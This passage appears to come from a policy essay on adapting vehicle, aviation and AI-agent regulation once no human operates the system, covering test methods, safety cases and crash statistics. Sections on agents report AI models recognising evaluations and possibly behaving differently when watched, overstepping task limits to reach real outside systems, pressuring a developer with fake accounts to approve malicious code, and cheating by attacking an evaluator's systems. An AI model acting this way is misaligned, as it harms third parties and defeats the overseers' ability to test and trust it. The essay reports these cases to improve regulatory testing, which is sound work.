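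GAO reported that by March 2025 approval times had fallen, and the FAA had not issued any special conditions or exemptions for aircraft under the new rules. Nobody knows yet whether the new rules have made flying safer, because so few of these aircraft were in service that the FAA expected to wait quite some time before it could analyse safety trends.

### Human limits inside performance requirements

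The new instrument rule lets manufacturers choose between a dial and a screen, but it is still written for a pilot who will look at the instrument. Software that flies an aircraft can take the reading directly as data, so it does not need conspicuous markings. Rewriting a design rule as a performance rule therefore does not always remove the assumption of a human operator. It may even make that assumption harder to find, since "conspicuous" is a less obvious clue than "foot control".

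A numerical requirement can also assume a human operator. Driving instructors often teach people to stay at least two seconds behind the car in front, which at 100 km/h is about 56 metres. Any vehicle can keep that gap and anyone can measure it, but it is based largely on the time people need to notice the car ahead braking and respond. The right gap for a machine could be shorter or longer.

A rule for AI agents might require a 30-second wait before any irreversible action so that the user can cancel. That may be enough for someone watching one agent, but someone watching 40 would have less than a second for each if they all paused at once. If another program does the checking, 30 seconds may be needlessly long. Drafters should record where each number came from so that their successors can tell whether the reason still applies.

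### How current AI texts are written

Documents on AI oversight usually mix design, performance and process requirements, so classifying each clause is more useful than classifying the document as a whole.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of controls and audits that the accord describes. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, binds the department.

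The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative began as research and standards work with no requirements of its own, so the NIST clause below comes from the agency's older catalogue of security controls.

| Clause | Form | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: a "stop" button or similar procedure | Design | Use it and see what stops |
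| AI Act, Article 9: risk management as a "continuous iterative process" | Process | Review the plans and records |
| White House accord: controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment | Process | Review the controls and try them out |
| White House accord: models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Performance | Test the models and count incidents |
| White House accord: an independent board committee that receives audit reports | Process, with a prescribed structure | Look at its membership and minutes |
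| Singapore: the company decides which actions need human approval | Process | Review its reasons and test the approval steps |
| Defense Department: "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Performance, without a measure | Unclear until someone defines "appropriate" |
| NIST: a limit on failed logins, at a number the organisation sets | Design, with a number the organisation chooses | Enter wrong passwords |

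The Defense Department's phrase resembles a performance requirement because it names a result and leaves the means open. But the directive does not say how much judgment is appropriate, and US officials have explained that the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is useful, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles may have no time to wait for approval of each shot, but an outsider would struggle to show that any particular weapon broke the rule. The department also relies partly on a process, in which senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

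Article 14 of the AI Act has a similar gap, because it requires effective oversight without specifying how many errors the overseers must catch. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting standards to supply the detail, somewhat as ASTM does for small aircraft. The standards will be voluntary, but once the EU formally recognises one, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

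A company could comply with a standard that only listed features for the overseer's screen, even if its overseers missed most errors. Regulators would learn whether the oversight worked if the standard instead required companies to plant known errors and report how many the overseers caught.

Singapore's framework advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and to audit regularly whether their human oversight is effective. Companies choose the approval points, which suits agents with very different jobs, but the framework sets no pass mark for the audit.

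NIST's clause leaves the number blank, and that approach is worth copying. A regulator could require every company to cap the number of records an agent can change in an hour and to justify the cap it chooses. An inspector could then test the cap without assessing the company's whole plan.

The White House accord consists mostly of process requirements, so a lot depends on who checks the companies' work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

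Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, asks in a Fortune commentary who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so the argument is partly commercial, but New Zealand's experience with private certifiers makes it a fair question. If AI companies write their own minimum standards and choose their own auditors, a clean audit may show only that a company met standards it found easy to meet.

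### Which form suits which agent risk

US meat inspection combines all three forms. Since 1997 processors have had to identify where contamination could enter and plan how to control it. When May studied the system, government laboratories also tested samples against an enforceable limit for Salmonella, and inspectors still examined individual carcasses.

The system had serious lapses. Inspectors failed to act against one beef plant that had repeated problems for about 18 months, until its owner recalled 19 million pounds of meat. Still, the Salmonella test is a good model for agent rules, because it lets a regulator check whether a firm's plan works without relying on the firm's records.

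For AI agents, the choice of form should depend on the risk:

- **Design requirements** suit serious risks for which there is a known safeguard that works whatever the agent does. Examples are a way to cut off the agent's access from outside, and a ban on giving it access that its task does not need.
- **Performance requirements** suit narrow tasks in which somebody can count the errors soon after they happen, such as issuing refunds or correcting addresses.
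- **Process requirements** suit open-ended tasks whose harms are hard to list in advance, such as those of a general office assistant. They also need a competent outsider who can reject a bad plan.

Many agents will need more than one type of requirement. The developer of an AI office assistant might have to plan for unexpected harms, pass a test on the refunds the assistant issues, and keep it out of the payroll system.

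Performance requirements need particular care when a company could gain by evading the test. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises agencies to plan their compliance testing and to consider large penalties where fraud or evasion is likely or costly. Penalties may deter a company from cheating, but they would not stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. The regulator would therefore also need evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

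Plain design rules can still be useful, even though the brake pedal requirement has aged badly. That requirement aged because it specified how a driver would work the brakes. A rule that an agent must not be able to edit its own logs does not depend on who operates the system or how capable the model is. A small company that could never write a convincing risk plan can follow it, and an inspector can test it by trying to change a log entry from the agent's account. A performance requirement would be a poor substitute, because an agent that had altered its logs might also have removed the evidence.

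## Rewriting tests that need a human to carry them out

Even after a regulator removes every mention of a person from a requirement, the test for compliance may still depend on a person doing the work. Suppose a rule forbids an electricity supplier from disconnecting customers who have paid. The rule applies to both clerks and software. But if inspectors have checked compliance by sitting beside a clerk and watching them handle each file, they will need another method once an AI agent does the work.

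NHTSA cannot run the test for Standard No. 126 on a car without a steering wheel. The standard covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding.

### A test that turns a steering wheel

Standard No. 126 is meant to prevent crashes in which the driver loses control of the car's direction, including rollovers. As NHTSA explained in 2019, it did not write the standard to regulate steering wheels. It assumed that every car would have one, so under its test procedure a programmed steering machine, which engineers mount on the wheel, "must be used".

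The machine is there because the steering has to be fast, precise and the same every time. Chaka, Blanco and colleagues (2021), in the second volume of the Virginia Tech research for NHTSA, describe the main steps:

1. Engineers warm up the brakes and tyres.
2. The machine turns the wheel slowly to find the angle at which the car corners at 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. This lets engineers scale the test to each car.
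3. With the car coasting at 50 mph, the machine steers one way, then the other, holds the wheel there for half a second and returns it to the centre. This takes just under two seconds.
4. The machine repeats the manoeuvre with larger and larger turns, starting at one and a half times the angle from step 2. The largest can reach 270 degrees, or three-quarters of a full turn.

Instruments record the steering angle, the sideways acceleration and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating as seen from above. A car that has begun to spin will keep rotating after the steering wheel is straight, so the yaw rate must fall to no more than 35% of its peak one second after the steering ends, and no more than 20% after 1.75 seconds. A car that peaked at 40 degrees per second would have to be down to 14 after one second. The standard also requires the car to move a minimum distance sideways,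 because a car could avoid spinning by not turning.

None of these limits depends on a steering wheel, which is only where the command enters the car. Some commenters suggested that NHTSA specify the angle of the front wheels instead of the steering wheel. The 2026 brake proposal makes a similar change by timing a stop from the electronic command instead of the pedal. But engineers would still need a way to make a car with no manual controls swerve on demand.

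NHTSA also considered replacing the manoeuvre with a road course on which the car would have to steer around obstacles. That would be closer to what the public cares about, but NHTSA thought designing an objective and repeatable course would take considerable research, so it looked for an option it could use sooner.

### Six ways to test a car with no controls

In 2019 NHTSA asked for comments on six methods, without saying which it preferred:

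- **Normal operation.** The engineer enters a destination, as a passenger would, and observes the drive. This is the most realistic method, and it could work for tyre pressure warnings, where the test mostly involves driving along a road. But the car will not go outside its operating limits, and a passenger has no way to request a violent swerve.
- **A pre-programmed test mode.** The manufacturer installs a library of test manoeuvres and the engineer picks one. The car should carry them out precisely, and the cost could be low because manufacturers could reuse programs from their own development work. But an engineer could not adjust fixed commands to suit a particular track, and a hacker who got into the library might make a car swerve in traffic.
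- **External control.** The engineer sends steering and braking commands from a separate device. NHTSA could keep most of its existing procedures and use the same device to move the car around the test site or stop it in an emergency. But the connection is another way in for hackers, and each manufacturer's cars might need a different device.
- **Simulation.** A computer model stands in for some or all of the car. It can cover far more conditions than a track can. But an accurate model may need the manufacturer's confidential software, and NHTSA might have to run the real test anyway to find out whether the model was right.
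- **Technical documents.** The manufacturer supplies diagrams, explanations and its own test results. These can show that a car has the required components. NHTSA already accepts documents for one part of the stability standard, because it could not develop a repeatable test for that part, but it called this "a measure of last resort".
- **A surrogate vehicle.** NHTSA tests a sister model that has a steering wheel. The existing test works unchanged. But if the surrogate failed, NHTSA might struggle to prove that the driverless car did not comply.

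NHTSA wanted to keep buying new cars from dealers and testing them, because a manufacturer may change a suspension part after certifying a car and accidentally alter how the stability system behaves. Testing a car from a dealer's lot can catch this, while documents and simulations based on the original design probably would not.

That is a good argument for the methods that use the actual car. But NHTSA acknowledged in a footnote that it might not be able to buy driverless cars this way if most of them belong to ride services. It would then have to get its test cars from the companies it was checking, which would make it easier for a company to supply an unusually good one.

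### What the Virginia Tech team found

The Virginia Tech team fitted a production car with motors and electronics so that software could drive it, then took it to NHTSA's research centre to run the stability test. NHTSA's staff had already tested the car there with the usual steering machine. In the most severe run, the yaw rate one second after the steering ended was 1.1% of its peak with the machine and 1.2% under software control. In a milder run, the figures were 5.1% and 3.7%, and all four are far below the limit of 35%.

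The tests used only one car, and the two sessions took place in June and December, so the temperature and track surface differed. Still, the result suggests that NHTSA could replace the steering machine without changing the pass mark.

In normal operation, a second research vehicle could follow a route and hold its speed, but it could not carry out the steering pattern this test required regardless of the car's path. Even the tyre warm-up might be impossible for many driverless cars, because it involves driving around a 30-metre circle at 0.5 to 0.6 g. The team estimated from road-design figures that such cars would probably stay within about 0.17 to 0.26 g in long bends. Another test required a speed above the limit in the vehicle's digital map of the site, so the team ran it at 25 mph instead.

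The simulation matched the track results well enough to be useful for this manoeuvre, but only after the team had measured the real car's suspension, steering, tyres and weight distribution. The team regarded simulation as a supplement to physical tests, not a substitute.

The team unexpectedly found that a steering motor strong enough for ordinary driving was too weak for the test, so they had to fit a stronger one. The most severe steering in the test reflects what some human drivers can do. An automated driving system (ADS) might never steer that sharply, in which case its manufacturer would have to install a stronger motor just to take the test. The stability control test would then set a minimum strength for steering motors, even though nobody had decided that cars needed stronger motors.

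A driverless car that never swerves may still need stability control, because even gentle steering can start a skid on ice. NHTSA may therefore need to change how the test provokes a skid rather than drop the test for these cars.

The team set out to show what was feasible, not to recommend one method, and it doubted that a single solution would work equally well for every standard. Most of the stakeholders it consulted came from industry, so its list of options may suit manufacturers better than a list drawn up with safety groups would. According to a VTTI project update, the team's next steps included trying programmed control and added human controls on the brake standard. The starting point in the 2026 brake proposal is an electronic command to brake, which would suit either a pre-programmed mode or an external controller because both can send that command at a chosen speed.

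### The same six methods for AI agents

Each of NHTSA's methods has a rough equivalent for an AI agent:

| For a car | For an agent | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Observing real use | Seeing how it handles ordinary requests | Rare emergencies may not come up |
| Pre-programmed test mode | A scripted set of tasks | Comparing one version with the next | The developer can train the agent on the tasks |
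| External control | An interface through which an evaluator changes the agent's inputs, tools and permissions | Probing a suspected weakness | The set-up may differ from the one customers use |
| Simulation | A simulated workplace with invented customers and money | Trying dangerous situations | The agent may notice that nothing is real |
| Technical documents | The developer's account of training, safeguards and known problems | Deciding what to test | They cannot confirm how the agent behaves |
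| Surrogate vehicle | A related model, such as the previous version | Early warning of problems | Small changes in training can alter behaviour |

To find out whether the electricity supplier's agent can resist fraud, a regulator needs both to observe its real work and to test it in a simulated workplace. The regulator could observe 10,000 real disconnections without seeing a single forged message. In a simulation, an evaluator could send the agent 200 forged requests to disconnect a neighbour in an afternoon. But the regulator would learn little from the simulation about how the agent copes with the supplier's real files, which are probably messier than anything an evaluator would invent.

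Developer documents may be more useful for agents than for cars, because a developer can say where its own tests are weak. For example, in its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A regulator who reads that knows to ask for evidence from outside the tests.

The comparison fails most clearly for external control. In the stability test, the engineer decides when to swerve, and the test measures how the car's equipment responds. It deliberately leaves out the ADS's judgment, but regulators usually want to test an agent's judgment. If an evaluator dictated each of the agent's actions, the test would measure only the supplier's billing software.

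A test can still be useful when the agent takes no part in it. For example, an evaluator can use the agent's account to check a ban on deleting records.

A test version may also differ from the product. The Virginia Tech team discussed one expert's suggestion that manufacturers could send NHTSA a special control unit with the conflicting driving limits switched off. The team pointed out that with enough changes, NHTSA might be testing a different car. Evaluators of AI models often face the same choice. Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it might do if they failed, but not how the product behaves with them on.

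Simulations of an agent's workplace can also be harder to contain than a test track, where an engineer can see whether there is a fence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had actually connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Nobody noticed the mistake until after the harm was done.

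### Passing by knowing the test

In 2018 NHTSA asked whether manufacturers might game a test. The agency imagined a driverless car following a fixed path through mock city blocks, where dummy pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles appeared at set places and times. A manufacturer could program the car to stop at those places on schedule, and it would hit nobody even without using its sensors.

The stability test is less vulnerable to this. Manufacturers know every detail of it, but they still have to build a car that stops rotating. Even if software recognised the steering pattern and reacted more strongly than usual, a pass would show that the car could physically stay under control. The mock city test is supposed to measure whether a car detects and responds to unexpected events, so its result is worthless if manufacturers know the script.

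Tests of AI agents are often more like the mock city, and an agent may work out that it is being tested without its developer's help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

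A model might consider that a request could be a test without believing it or behaving any differently. But the figure still weakens the test, because it leaves almost nothing to compare the results with. If the model behaved well in 100 such cases, it would have considered the possibility of a test in all but about four. Those four would be very little evidence of how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, which is what the regulator wants to know.

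Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's figures. Investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are not directly comparable with AISI's 96%, because the two organisations ran different tests and looked for different things.

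The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap because regulators can't correct for a bias of unknown size and direction. If a regulator knew that a model was twice as careful in tests as in real use, it could allow for the difference.

A model that suspects it is being tested could even behave worse, if it decides that nobody real can get hurt. This may partly explain what happened when AISI tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, in July 2026. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's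 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the task in simulated copies and found little support for the explanation that the model was just playing along with an exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

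One recommendation is that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since an agent that harms people whenever it wrongly concludes they are fictional is dangerous. It also means that a failure deserves more weight than a pass, because a failure shows that the agent will do the harmful thing in at least some circumstances, whereas a pass may show only that it recognised the test.

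XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Either training had improved the models, or they had become better at recognising an evaluation. A regulator deciding whether to relax a rule would need to know which explanation is correct, but could not tell from the test scores alone.

Agents can also cheat without pretending to be safe. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

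### Making tests harder to game

NHTSA buys the cars it tests from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot prepare a special car for the test. A regulator of AI agents could similarly open an ordinary customer account, under a name the developer would not recognise, and test the agent without notice so that the developer could not substitute a more careful version.

The agent might still recognise the test from its content, because an invented company with six tidy files and an exposed password does not look much like a real workplace. Evaluators could make their cases more convincing by starting from real ones. For the electricity supplier, they might copy last month's disconnection files, remove the customers' names and add a recent payment to some of the files. An agent that follows the rule should leave the customers with added payments connected.

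A regulator could go further and test the agent in its actual job. It could rent a few empty flats, open accounts with the supplier, pay the bills and wait to see whether the agent tries to cut off the power. Because the accounts would be real, the agent would see few signs that it was being tested, and because the flats are empty, a mistake would inconvenience nobody. This would be slow, and it would work only for harms that can be staged safely. After what happened in AISI's test, no regulator should try it with an agent that could reach outsiders' computers.

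Keeping the cases secret would conflict with NHTSA's practice of publishing its procedures and its duty to use repeatable tests. As a compromise, the regulator could publish the kinds of situation it will use, how it will score them and the pass mark, then draw new cases at random for each test. In NHTSA's mock city, inspectors would announce that pedestrians will step into the road, but not where or when.

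Two inspectors would then use different cases, but their scores should be close if each uses enough of them. An unlucky draw could still fail a good product, so the developer should have a right to a second draw. The regulator should also retire cases after use, because a developer that has seen them can train on them.

Scores should rest on evidence that the agent can't alter. The Virginia Tech team faced a simple version of this problem with pre-programmed tests, where an engineer might have to trust that the car was carrying out its commands. The team suggested measuring the movement of a part inside the steering system. For an agent, the billing system's records can show which customers lost power, whatever the agent reports.

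A regulator can use the same records to compare tests with real use. Volkswagen's cheating came to light after researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road and got much worse results than the laboratory had. Suppose the supplier's agent looks for a recent payment before 99% of disconnections in tests, but the billing records show it does so before only 90% in real use. The agent may have recognised the tests, or the real files may be harder, but either way the regulator should stop relying on the 99% figure.

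Searching records on this scale is possible but not foolproof. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is somewhat reassuring, but a regulator could learn more by planting a few violations in the records and counting how many the search finds.

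Evaluators can also measure how much suspicion matters by running the same case with and without a mention that an auditor is watching. If the agent checks for payments equally often either way, that is some evidence that it does not behave better when it thinks it is being watched. But this would be weaker evidence for a model like Mythos 5.2, which might suspect a test in both versions.

For the most serious harms, regulators should put more weight on tests whose results do not depend on what the agent believes. If the agent's account has no permission to disconnect a hospital, the billing system will reject the command whether or not the agent thinks the hospital is real.

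## Setting how safe the system must be without the human

A test needs a pass mark, but many rules written for people never had one because they relied on a licence or qualification instead. The federal vehicle standards have no pass mark for driving, so they don't cover whether an automated driving system (ADS) should have braked sooner.

In the meantime, NHTSA can use its authority over defects. According to Covington, it did so in May 2026 when it began investigating Avride, a developer of self-driving cars, after crashes in Texas. NHTSA said each crash involved the system's competence at changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, or responding to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. A driving examiner can check skills like these before a person gets a licence, but NHTSA began its review after the cars had crashed.

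### Which should come first

NHTSA is now much further along in removing barriers, which manufacturers wanted first, than in developing the driving standard that safety advocates wanted first. In July 2026 it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up work on performance standards for automated driving. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* calls the consortium A2SCEND (others write ASCEND) and identifies SAE Industry Technologies Consortia as the partner. If the work takes the full three years, it will end in mid-2029, and NHTSA would still have to propose and finalise a standard. The amendments on brakes, windshields and gear displays could be final long before that.

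The best argument for removing barriers first is that nobody can write a good driving standard without data, and much of that data has to come from cars on the road. NHTSA made reporting a condition of Zoox's commercial exemption expressly to help the agency develop a national standard, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Also, if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, waiting means some people will die in crashes that an earlier rollout would have prevented.

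The advocates' best argument is that removing the barriers before there is a driving standard would weaken NHTSA's bargaining power. NHTSA uses exemptions to impose conditions on how a company operates, and it expects that once it has updated its standards, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". A company that now has to report to NHTSA every month could then sell the same car without those conditions. On June 26, 2026, the day it proposed the brake amendment, NHTSA also withdrew a possible substitute, AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the previous administration had proposed. Covington reports that companies had suggested few would join, and that safety advocates had worried a voluntary programme would be too weak.

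NHTSA could address much of the advocates' concern before the full standard is ready by requiring stronger reporting from the day each old requirement ends. Companies already have to report certain crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, wants the reports to include the miles driven with the ADS engaged, whether the car had left its operating limits, and whether a remote assistant was involved. The mileage is essential because ten crashes in a million miles is a much worse record than ten in a hundred million.

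### Which human driver to use as the benchmark

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law already defined careless driving in almost the same words, as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to one person's conduct after the event, whereas a regulator authorising a fleet has to apply it in advance to millions of journeys.

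A careful and competent driver is also safer than the average one. Crash statistics include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and in the US about 30% of road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. An ADS that only matched the average would therefore be much less safe than a sober, attentive person. The British principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall, so matching today's average would not be enough.

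The United Nations adopted a similar benchmark in 2026. Its global technical regulation on ADS requires the systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The UN's vehicle forum approved it on June 24 with US support, but the regulation does not bind American manufacturers unless NHTSA makes its own rule. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice published before the vote, each participating country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text or explain in writing why it cannot.

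A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an official authority approves a model before sale. It is not yet in force. The formal notice of July 30 (United Nations, 2026) gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

In the US, the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill, would set a benchmark for automated trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, but not for most robotaxis. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite that title, the full House had neither debated nor voted on the bill by November 6, and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress, according to Davis (2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). Davis opposes the bill and objects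 that the Democrat likely to lead the committee wants to start the 2027 negotiations from it.

| | Benchmark | Who judges | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act | Careful and competent human drivers | The government, before authorising the vehicle | For details to come; the law reform bodies behind the Act recommended a safety case |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A competent and careful human driver | A national approval authority, before sale | A safety case, an audit of safety management, and virtual, track and road tests |
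| BUILD America 250 Act (bill) | A human-driven commercial vehicle | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicle | A safety case |

The bill's benchmark is the least demanding of the three if "human-driven" means driven by an average trucker, though professional drivers may be better than average motorists. The bill would also require a human operator on board school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, however safe the ADS was. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* asks whether this might make those vehicles less safe than they could be. It might, but a person on a school bus also looks after the children, which the benchmark does not cover.

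None of the three benchmarks includes a number. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers, told NHTSA that the UN benchmark neither defines the human baseline nor specifies how to demonstrate equivalence. The Alliance concluded that writing the benchmark into law now would be premature. Consumer Reports made much the same complaint but wanted NHTSA to add measurable criteria and finish enforceable standards.

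The Alliance has a strong legal argument, since US vehicle standards have to be objective. It also objected to the draft's clause that an ADS "shall not cause collisions", because even a very good driver cannot always stop in time. It would prefer pass marks for specific scenarios. For example, a standard might set the speed from which a car must stop when a child steps out from behind a parked van. This would be much easier to test than "competent and careful", but as with NHTSA's mock city, a manufacturer could design for the chosen scenarios.

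### Who checks the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to run driverless trucks on one motorway in dry weather. Its main claim might be that the trucks are at least as safe there as trucks with human drivers. That claim depends on smaller ones, for example that the truck detects stopped vehicles in time and that it can pull over safely if a sensor fails. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as track tests or simulations, and the company has to explain why that evidence is enough. A reviewer can then look for the claim with the weakest support, such as one about night driving backed only by daytime tests.

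According to Baker Donelson, a safety case under the House bill would have to describe the vehicle's hardware, software and operating limits, the company's engineering and testing methods, its cybersecurity plan, and how it monitors safety in use. It would also have to explain how the ADS performs particular tasks, such as detecting pedestrians and cyclists. Sidley notes that the bill leaves open how regulators would judge whether the case was good enough. A separate bill covering cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, would let NHTSA set "objective content requirements" and see the safety case on request, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An inspector could check objectively that a safety case had all the required content, but its argument could still be bad.

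In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open.

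Consumer Reports fears the same outcome for cars if safety cases become "unreviewed self-attestations", and asks that NHTSA or outside experts check them independently. The Alliance replies that outside review would still be subjective, because the result would depend on the reviewer's judgment. This is true, but a reviewer who had to sign off the Nimrod's safety case might still have asked about the open hazards. The Alliance's objection is a better reason to keep safety cases out of the FMVSS and put them in a separate regulation, as it also suggests.

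The UN texts give officials more power to check than the House bill does, but they still depend heavily on judgment. A co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*). In a September paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no specific provision for assessing them. An approval authority could struggle to refuse a vehicle under such a requirement, or two authorities could assess it differently.

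### How many miles are enough

A safety case for driverless cars would be more convincing if the company could show that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. This is hard to show because human drivers cause quite few deaths per mile.

Suppose a car has a fixed chance *p* of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a given value of *p* would make a clean record less than 5% likely, a regulator can rule that value out with 95% confidence. So the highest rate still consistent with the record comes from setting

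(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars really were 20% better than human drivers, showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

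If a regulator set a stricter benchmark by excluding the 30% of deaths that involve drunk drivers, the human rate would fall to about 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles, and the distance required would rise to roughly 390 million miles.

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same. If the company changes the software after 200 million miles, the regulator has to decide how many of those miles still count. Counting none would discourage companies from fixing problems, but counting all of them would be unsafe after a major redesign.

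Injuries are a more practical measure because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that RAND used, a car would need to drive only about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. Near misses are more common still. A European Commission paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, tested several warning signs on a large set of recorded human driving that included 1,402 crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. It would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But this result applies to human drivers. An ADS that reacts faster may be safe at a distance where a person would not be, and it may crash for reasons unrelated to distance.

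### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes the most detailed safety comparison with human drivers. By June 2025 its cars had driven 96 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 80% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The human crash rates come mainly from police records in those areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive and for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

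Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because they do not depend on police reports. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and from Waymo found two injury claims against Waymo in 25.3 million miles, counting claims still open, where human drivers would have had about 26. Luck could produce a count that low even if the true average were about seven, which would still be more than 70% below the human figure.

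This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they operate, but it has several limits. Waymo's own staff did much of the analysis. The miles come from a few mostly warm cities, and the great majority were driven on ordinary streets rather than motorways. The human drivers were in cars of all ages, so Waymo's newer brakes and sensors may explain part of the difference. The results also apply only to Waymo's system.

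Deaths are still the hardest outcome to assess. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about one death in 96 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the 3/*n* rule would only show that their death rate was below about 3.1 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. A few people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. A regulator has to decide beforehand whether to count crashes like that, because one death can change the result so much.

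Crash rates also miss some failures. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road at once and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars can treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the outage caused a surge of these requests. Human drivers also get confused at dark traffic lights, but they don't all rely on the same remote staff to confirm what to do.

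### The human baseline for an agent

Car regulators at least know how often people die on the roads, but for most work that AI agents do, nobody has counted human errors nearly as well.

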